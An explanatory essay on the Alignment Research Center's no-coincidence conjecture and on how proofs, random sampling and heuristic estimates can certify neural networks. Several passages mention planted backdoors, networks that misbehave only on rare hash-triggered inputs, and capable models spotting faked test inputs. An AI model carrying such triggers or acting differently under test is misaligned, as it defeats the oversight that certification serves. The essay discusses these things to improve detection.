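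The lower bound of 10⁻⁶³⁵ comes from networks that have the repaired property for a reason. Suppose that the 500 tested rows of the last matrix nearly cancel, so that their sum has a seventh of its usual length. The 500 outputs for any input then almost add up to zero, so they can all be negative only if every one of them is very small. This is so unlikely that it should not happen for any of even 2^1000 inputs. Random rows nearly cancel in this way with probability about 10⁻⁶³⁴, which is far larger than the chance of having the property by luck. V can recognise these networks by adding up the rows, without an advice string. The near-cancellation has the same role here as the wire that always flips its bit in reversible circuits.

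The repaired version would still need to fix how many digits of each weight V reads. Gaussian weights are real numbers, so without a fixed precision one can't count networks or measure their size. With 16 bits per weight, a network of width 1,000 and 40 layers takes about 640 million bits to write down. If the outputs were independent, the surprise of the property would be about 5 × 10¹⁵⁰ bits, which is far larger, so the property passes Hilton's test for an outrageous coincidence.

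A fast search algorithm could also make the repaired conjecture trivially true. If it found a hit in almost every random network, V could run it and accept exactly when it failed, as with 3-SAT formulas with 3n clauses. This is a real possibility for a single layer. In 2006 Alfredo Braunstein and Riccardo Zecchina reported a message-passing algorithm that solves Krauth and Mézard's storage problem at close to the maximum load, well beyond n/2 patterns. It is not known whether similar methods can find hits behind dozens of random tanh layers. If the layers scramble the inputs well enough, V should have no such shortcut.

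Dunbar and Aaronson say they are agnostic about whether their conjecture is true. They offer it as the "correct" neural-network counterpart of ARC's conjecture and hope that others will follow it up. Nobody appears to have published a proof, a refutation or a revised statement since. The count above does not affect their theorem, which is about which networks could serve as a baseline.

### Low loss as the surprising property

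The conjecture covers every network that never gives an all-negative output on the tested coordinates, including trained networks. Random networks only define what counts as surprising. If the conjecture is true, a trained network with this property must have a short explanation for it. But ARC wants to explain a different surprising fact, that a trained network has low loss.

A reader of the Alignment Research Center's post urged the center to show that its abstract conjecture implies the concrete result it wants, or is even equivalent to it. The reader sketched a possible version of that result for transformers, the type of network behind most language models. In this version, a computable process generates random text that is much more predictable than uniformly random characters, and the property is that a transformer has a low average loss when predicting this text. The verifier has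 to satisfy the same two clauses, with transformers in place of circuits.

ARC's conjecture does not imply the reader's version. One can translate a transformer into a reversible circuit by keeping its intermediate results, but the circuit would consist of long, regular blocks of adders and multipliers. V could recognise every such circuit by counting the gates of each type, and accept it whether or not the original transformer had the property. A conjecture that uses random reversible circuits as its baseline therefore gives little information about networks, which is a good reason to look for a baseline of random networks, as Dunbar and Aaronson did.

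The reader's sketch also has the weakness of ARC's first draft, because V could work by testing a few inputs. The reader thought this was impossible, since a transformer with low average loss can still have high loss on any few texts, but V does not have to prove that the loss is low. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a transformer that predicts nothing useful has a loss of about ln 50,000, or 10.8, per token. If low loss means less than 4, V could run the transformer on a fixed pseudorandom sample of texts and accept if the average loss was below 7. Almost all random transformers would fail this test.

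V must accept every transformer with low loss, including any that does badly on the sample. If the loss per token is bounded, the chance that a random sample is misleading about a given transformer falls exponentially with the sample size. A single sample somewhat larger than the number of bits in the weights is then enough for all transformers of that size. If pseudorandom texts work as well as random ones, which is a standard kind of assumption, the reader's conjecture is true and V needs no advice string.

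Sampling can estimate an average, such as a network's loss, but cannot find very rare events. To test whether explanations exist, a version of the conjecture for trained networks would therefore probably have to concern something a network never does, such as giving an all-negative output or producing a particular string. Such a version fits ARC's interest in rare disasters better than its interest in low loss.

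Low loss depends on the data as well as the network. Another reader asked whether the Alignment Research Center (ARC) would accept the explanation that a network has learned a compressed lookup table of its dataset and interpolates between the entries. ARC replied that its best guess at an explanation at the time was a model of the network's activations, which would include the regularities the network had learned from its data. The reader objected that most of a language model's low loss comes from vast knowledge, and much less from anything resembling intelligence. If so, an explanation of low loss would be mostly a list of facts, and could leave out the behavior that matters for safety. Christiano's 2026 plan to allow brute facts only about the outside world partly addresses this kind of worry, but no version of the no-coincidence conjecture includes that distinction yet.

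### From random weights to trained weights

A theorem about random weights is only a starting point, because the correlation map can fail completely after training. The map assumes that each neuron's weights are independent of the activations it receives, but training adjusts the weights in response to those activations. A random network treats every pair of inputs with a correlation of 0.9 alike, but one such pair might be a photograph of a cat and one of a dog, and a trained network has learned to give them different outputs.

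Networks whose outputs start out independent may also be poor choices for training. They have no initial tendency to give similar answers to similar inputs, and random networks in this chaotic regime tend to generalise badly after training. So the networks that make the best baseline for the conjecture may be rather different from those developers want to use.

The Alignment Research Center's own method of estimating a network's average output, cumulant propagation, has the same gap. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* compares the task to a proof by induction, in which networks with random weights are the base case and the inductive step handles the changes that training makes. Cumulant propagation tracks the lowest-order departures from a Gaussian distribution, but in a trained network specific higher-order departures can matter much more.

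For example, let A and B be independent and equally likely to be 1 or −1, and let D = A × B. Each variable averages 0 and each pair is uncorrelated, as with three independent coin flips, but A × B × D is always 1. A summary of averages and covariances could not predict the behavior of a later neuron that responds to all three together. A layer of 1,000 neurons has about 166 million triples, and the number of groups grows rapidly with group size, so an estimator cannot track them all.

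The Alignment Research Center suspects that an advice string could identify which higher-order departures to track, and that an algorithm could update the string after each training step. The advice could instead describe a structured distribution of weights from which the network's actual weights look like a random draw. In the example, this distribution might specify that D's weights copy the product of A and B and leave everything else random. The estimator would then handle the trained network much as it handles a random one.

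The Alignment Research Center doubts that this works quite as stated. Suppose a network first applies a one-way function to its own weights, then uses the result in all its later computation. A compact description of the weights might reveal nothing useful about that result, which may be what needs describing.

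## What its truth or failure would mean for certifying a network

A developer can use a formal proof, random sampling or a heuristic estimate to support a claim that a trained network is accurate or that it never gives some dangerous output. The conjecture concerns the reasoning behind heuristic estimates, so its importance for certifying networks depends on what proofs and sampling can already do.

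### What a formal proof costs

A formal proof holds for every input its statement covers. An independent program can check it, so nobody has to trust whoever found it. Some tools that verify neural networks already produce such proofs, according to *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025). They cannot yet do so when they replace a network with a smaller approximation, which is a promising way to handle larger networks.

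The simplest way to prove something about a network is to run it on every possible input and record the results. This is infeasible for a language model, since there are about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ possible texts of 1,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000. A shorter proof has to use some understanding of how the network works.

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) measured how much such understanding shortens a proof. With funding from ARC, the researchers trained 151 very small transformers to output the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. On average, the networks were right on 99.92% of the 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs. Inspecting the weights showed that the network gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the number just below it, then copies the numbers to the output in proportion to that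 attention, so the largest one dominates.

| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Accuracy it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2⁴⁷, about 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check only simpler sequences | 2²⁵, about 34 million | 95.3% |
| Bound parts of the network separately | 2²¹, about 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, without allowing for a shared input | 2²¹, about 2 million | 34.9% |

The proof that takes 34 million operations relies on the fact that if one of these transformers is right about certain sequences with at most three different numbers, it must also be right about the more varied sequences related to them. The saving grows quickly with the length of the list. For ten numbers instead of four, running every input would take about 170 billion times as many operations, while this proof would take only about six times as many.

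The proofs that take the least compute find the worst case for each of several parts of the network separately and add the results. This can be far too pessimistic. Suppose one part contributes y and another contributes −y, where y can be anything between −5 and 5. The total is always 0, but bounding each part separately only guarantees that it is at least −10. Accounting for one dependence of this kind raised the guaranteed accuracy from 34.9% to 70.2%.

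Small errors caused more trouble. Gross and colleagues replaced several of the network's matrices with simpler ones that were nearly exact. But they had to assume that the small errors combined in the worst possible way, so the resulting bound was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, too large to be useful. They suspect that there is often no short, human-readable explanation of why such errors don't build up, and they suggest replacing worst-case guarantees with heuristic ones.

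Later work on small networks has had the same difficulty. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, studied networks that add two numbers modulo 59. They found that the neurons approximate an integral, with each neuron supplying one rectangle under a curve. Without running the network on every input, they could guarantee only that the error was at most 48 to 70% of the integral's value, while the actual error was 3 to 5%.

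*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) reports proofs for 100 networks that combine two rearrangements of five objects. The proofs took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for running every input. They guaranteed nearly 100% accuracy for about half the networks and 0% for the rest, although running every input showed that all the networks were almost perfectly accurate. Many of the networks with a 0% guarantee did not work the way the proof assumed.

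People wrote each of these proofs by hand for a particular task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes a way to automate this using a crosscoder, a second network that learns to represent the activations in all of a network's layers as combinations of one shared set of features. For a small language model that writes simple stories, the method gave useful bounds within single layers but none for the whole model. The error bound at each layer is the previous layer's bound times the most that the layer could stretch a difference, plus the layer's own error. If every layer could double a difference and added an error of 1, the bound after ten layers would be 1,023.

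### What random sampling can certify

Testing a network on random inputs requires no understanding of how it works. If N runs on independently drawn inputs produce no failure, the failure rate is below about 3/N with 95% confidence, because a network that failed more often would pass all N runs less than 5% of the time. This holds for any network, including one that has been tampered with, as long as the inputs in use come from the same distribution as the test inputs.

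Sampling is hard to beat for estimating averages. Testing a network that finds the largest of four numbers on 100,000 random lists would estimate its accuracy to within about half a percentage point, with 99% confidence. That takes fewer than 1% of the runs needed to try every list, and the estimate is much closer to the true accuracy than any guarantee from the proofs that take the least compute.

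Sampling cannot support a claim that something never happens. Even a claim that it happens less than once in a billion runs requires about three billion runs without a failure. *ARC's outperforming random sampling explained* illustrates the problem using a lock that opens on only one combination. If there are a million combinations, guessing that a random one has zero chance of working gives a squared error of 10⁻¹², while estimating the chance from 1,000 random tries gives an average squared error of about 10⁻⁹. The guess is more accurate, but it doesn't help anyone who needs to know whether the lock can open.

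A change of inputs can also invalidate the result. Hilton points out that testers may be unable to produce the inputs that matter, because a capable model could notice inconsistencies in faked documents. In an extreme case, a network might misbehave only on inputs whose cryptographic hash is a long string of zeros. Such hash functions are easy to compute but hard to invert, so nobody could expect to find one of these inputs by searching.

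More sophisticated sampling helps estimate the probabilities of rare events. In experiments on small trained language models (transformers with one to four layers), Hilton and his colleagues chose output tokens with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. They gave each estimation method computation equal to about 100,000 runs of the model and measured the true probabilities with a billion runs. The best methods drew inputs from an altered distribution, in which the rare output was more common, and corrected for the change. A method that split the activations of the network's final hidden layer into two parts and recombined them as if they were independent beat plain sampling but not these methods.

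### What a heuristic estimate adds

A heuristic estimate has no confidence level, unlike a sampling result, but it also doesn't have to assume the worst case, as a proof does. Suppose a calculation involves 100 errors of size 1 whose signs are unrelated. Their total is typically about 10, but a proof has to allow for a total of 100 unless it can rule that out, even though the chance that all the signs agree is only about one in 10³⁰. Much of the work in a formal proof is ruling out such coincidences. The no-coincidence principle implies that they would not happen without a reason, so an estimator can discount them until someone finds a reason.

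Estimates also fail because of overlooked reasons. For example, an estimate of 10⁻¹⁸ for the probability that three one-in-a-million conditions all hold assumes that they are independent. If a single neuron triggered all three, the estimate would be too low by a factor of a trillion. More computing time reduces sampling error, but this estimate stays wrong until somebody notices the neuron.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) plans to train models against its estimates, which would test them more severely than an ordinary audit does. Suppose one candidate network in 10,000 has a hidden connection that makes it look safer than it is. A random pick would rarely be one of these, but a search through a million candidates for the lowest estimated risk would come across about 100 of them and tend to favour them. ARC therefore wants an estimator that is robust to adversaries, which is a stronger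 requirement than accuracy on typical networks.

### What truth would deliver

The conjecture guarantees that an accepted advice string exists, but not that anyone can find it. Trying every string of 200 bits would take about 10⁶⁰ attempts. Hilton's example is a planted backdoor, which may be impossible to detect efficiently, so an estimator would need advice that points it out. Wu and colleagues expect the same difficulty with trained networks and networks an adversary has chosen, and think estimators for them will probably need access to the training or selection process. The developer might then be able to supply advice that an outside auditor could not reconstruct.

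Dunbar and Aaronson write that the conjecture, if true, would be evidence that rare behaviors create detectable structure, which would make interpretability feasible. Detectable here means that someone with the right advice could check the structure. Interpretability researchers also have to discover it, which would require an efficient way to find the advice.

Acceptance would also be weak evidence for property P. Since V may accept advice for up to 1% of random circuits, the conjecture guarantees only that acceptance raises the odds of P by a factor of at least 100. The count of surviving bits suggests that one random circuit in 10⁴²⁶ has the property at n = 20. If so, an accepted random circuit might still have only a one in 10⁴²⁴ chance of having it.

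Even that factor isn't guaranteed for a trained or tampered network, because the one per cent allowance applies only to random circuits. Someone who wanted to pass off a faulty circuit could start with one that V accepts because of an unusual feature, such as leaving its first n wires unchanged, then alter it so that a single input breaks the property but the feature remains. V would probably still accept the altered circuit.

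The verifier in the work on group-operation networks also receives a string π that explains the network, but it must return a valid lower bound on accuracy whatever the string contains. Without that rule, it could accept a string that merely stated a high accuracy. The drawback is that the bound is sometimes 0% for an excellent network. ARC's verifier, by contrast, never misses a circuit with property P if it gets the right advice, but it sometimes accepts circuits without P. A verifier that never made either kind of error would require NP to equal coNP.

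Running V could prove only that a particular circuit lacks property P, and only if V rejected every advice string up to the permitted length. Nobody could run V on all those strings, and a single input that breaks the property would prove the same thing much more simply.

The advice also need not describe the circuit's structure in any natural sense. If V accepted every circuit that a fast program can print from a shorter text, accepted advice would show that the circuit was unusual but give no reason to expect it to have property P. For people who certify networks, whether some verifier exists would matter less than whether its method works on networks.

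### The exact negation

The conjecture is false if, for every polynomial-time verifier V and every polynomial limit on the length of the advice, at least one of these statements is true:

- Some circuit with property P has no advice string within the limit that V accepts.
- For some n, V accepts an advice string for more than 1% of random circuits.

As in the weak conjecture, the count of random circuits should include only those that lack property P.

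If the conjecture is false, every verifier must fail at infinitely many values of n. A verifier that failed at only finitely many values could avoid those failures by trying all 2^(2n) inputs at those values. This would add at most a constant amount of work, so the verifier would still run in polynomial time.

The 1% threshold is arbitrary, so the conjecture could be false even if some verifier accepted every circuit with property P and only 2% of random circuits. Hardly anyone would then conclude that circuits have no explanation. The argument in *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* could rule out this outcome if its extra assumption also held for sets containing up to 2% of random circuits. With δ = 1/2, a single round would reduce the error rate from 2% to 1%, so a failure at 1% would imply a failure at 2%. The assumption is doubtful, but if it held, the conjecture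 would be more demanding and its failure more serious.

### Whether inscrutable circuits would be common

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) says it might lose faith that neural networks are explainable, and change its research direction, if the conjecture is false. ARC uses "explainable" to mean completely explainable, though not necessarily to people. Its prediction is reasonable, because its confidence rests on the no-coincidence principle. A counterexample among circuits would remove that general reason to expect explanations, although trained networks might still have them.

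Dunbar and Aaronson write that the conjecture's failure would be evidence that "inscrutable circuits can be common" and that we should expect to find them inside AI models. Neither claim follows from the failure alone.

If the conjecture is false, every verifier that stays within the one per cent allowance misses at least one circuit with property P at each of infinitely many sizes. For n = 20, ARC's distribution contains about 10⁵⁶⁰³³ circuits, and about 10⁵⁵⁶⁰⁷ of them have property P because of a surviving bit. A verifier that recognised all of these but missed one other circuit with the property would still fail at that size, even though that circuit would be a vanishingly small fraction of the circuits with the property.

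The missed circuits would be inscrutable in a strong sense, even if they were rare. Suppose they all shared some feature that short advice could confirm and that hardly any random circuits had. Adding a rule for that feature would then repair the verifier, provided it still accepted no more than 1% of random circuits. But if the conjecture is false, no such repair can catch every missed circuit.

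To show that missed circuits are common, one would have to prove that every verifier within the allowance misses a sizeable share, perhaps a tenth, of the circuits with property P. That is a separate claim about typical circuits with the property. Dunbar and Aaronson describe the conjecture as a measure of what methods that look inside a model can do on average. That description fits the clause about random circuits, but the clause about circuits with property P allows no exceptions, so it sets a worst-case standard.

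What we learned from a disproof would depend on its method. A nonconstructive disproof of the kind Neyman suggested might not show even roughly how many circuits each verifier misses. One that used a counting argument, like Ilango's theorem about demi-bits, might show that inscrutable circuits are plentiful, at least within some family.

Showing that AI models contain such circuits would take a further argument, because training does not draw networks at random from all those with some surprising property. If the training program, its random seed and its data can be written in fewer bits than the weights, they form a short description of the network. A verifier could accept every network with such a description and still reject almost all random ones, just as it could accept a scrambled circuit given the seed used to scramble it. So if the conjecture failed for networks, the counterexamples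 would not have to include any trained on small or artificial datasets.

This reasoning does not extend to large language models, whose training data can be much longer than their weights. For example, 100 billion weights of 16 bits each take 1.6 trillion bits, while a training set of 10 trillion tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 takes about 160 trillion. Someone who could choose that much data might be able to steer training to almost any set of weights, so the training record would no longer distinguish the network from random ones. An inscrutable language model is therefore possible, but a failure of the conjecture for circuits would be only indirect evidence that training produces one.

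### What a failure would leave standing

A failure of the conjecture would not affect statistical guarantees from sampling, because these depend on choosing inputs at random. They would still support claims about averages and moderately rare events, but not claims that something never happens.

If the conjecture failed, proofs about particular networks would remain valid. The proofs for networks that find the largest of four numbers and for networks that compute group operations don't rely on every circuit having an explanation. Researchers would still have to find out case by case whether a short proof exists. A failure would imply that some circuits with property P have no short proof of it, but most complexity theorists already believe this because they think NP differs from coNP.

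Partial explanations would also remain possible. The Alignment Research Center raises the possibility that people can understand "some bits and pieces" of a network's behavior but not all of it, and most interpretability research aims for no more than that. The proofs about group operations show how a partial explanation can be useful. For the 55 of the 100 networks that seemed to work as the explanation described, the average guaranteed accuracy was 91.7%. The proofs gave little or no guarantee for most of the others, so the researchers could see where their understanding was incomplete.

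Developers need explanations only for the networks they use, so they could also train those networks to be easier to explain. Some indirect evidence supports this approach. Gross and colleagues studied networks that find the largest of four numbers, and found that proofs of the same length could guarantee more accuracy when an important matrix was closer to a very simple form. Training might encourage such forms. In the work on group operations, one type of network that did not fit the explanation also had a higher loss and larger weights, which suggests that training had settled on a poorer solution.

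Nobody has shown this for a language model. *Interactions between crosscoder features* comes closest, but its penalty changes only the crosscoder that describes the network, not the network itself. The penalty encourages each neuron to depend mainly on one feature at a time. It raised the largest feature's average share of a neuron's input from 30% to 80%, while the error in reconstructing the network's activations rose by about 20%. With a milder penalty, keeping only the largest feature at each neuron of the middle layer preserved 63% of the performance that the full crosscoder recovered, compared with 10% without a penalty. These results suggest that we can make explanations easier to check with a modest loss of accuracy, but they aren't evidence that we can make networks easier to explain.

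The conjecture's failure would matter most in practice when nobody can find an explanation. If some version of the conjecture holds for networks, every network with the surprising property has an explanation, so a thorough search that finds nothing is evidence that the network lacks the property. If no such version holds, a network may have the property without having an explanation. Developers could still require an explanation before relying on a network, but they would sometimes reject safe networks.
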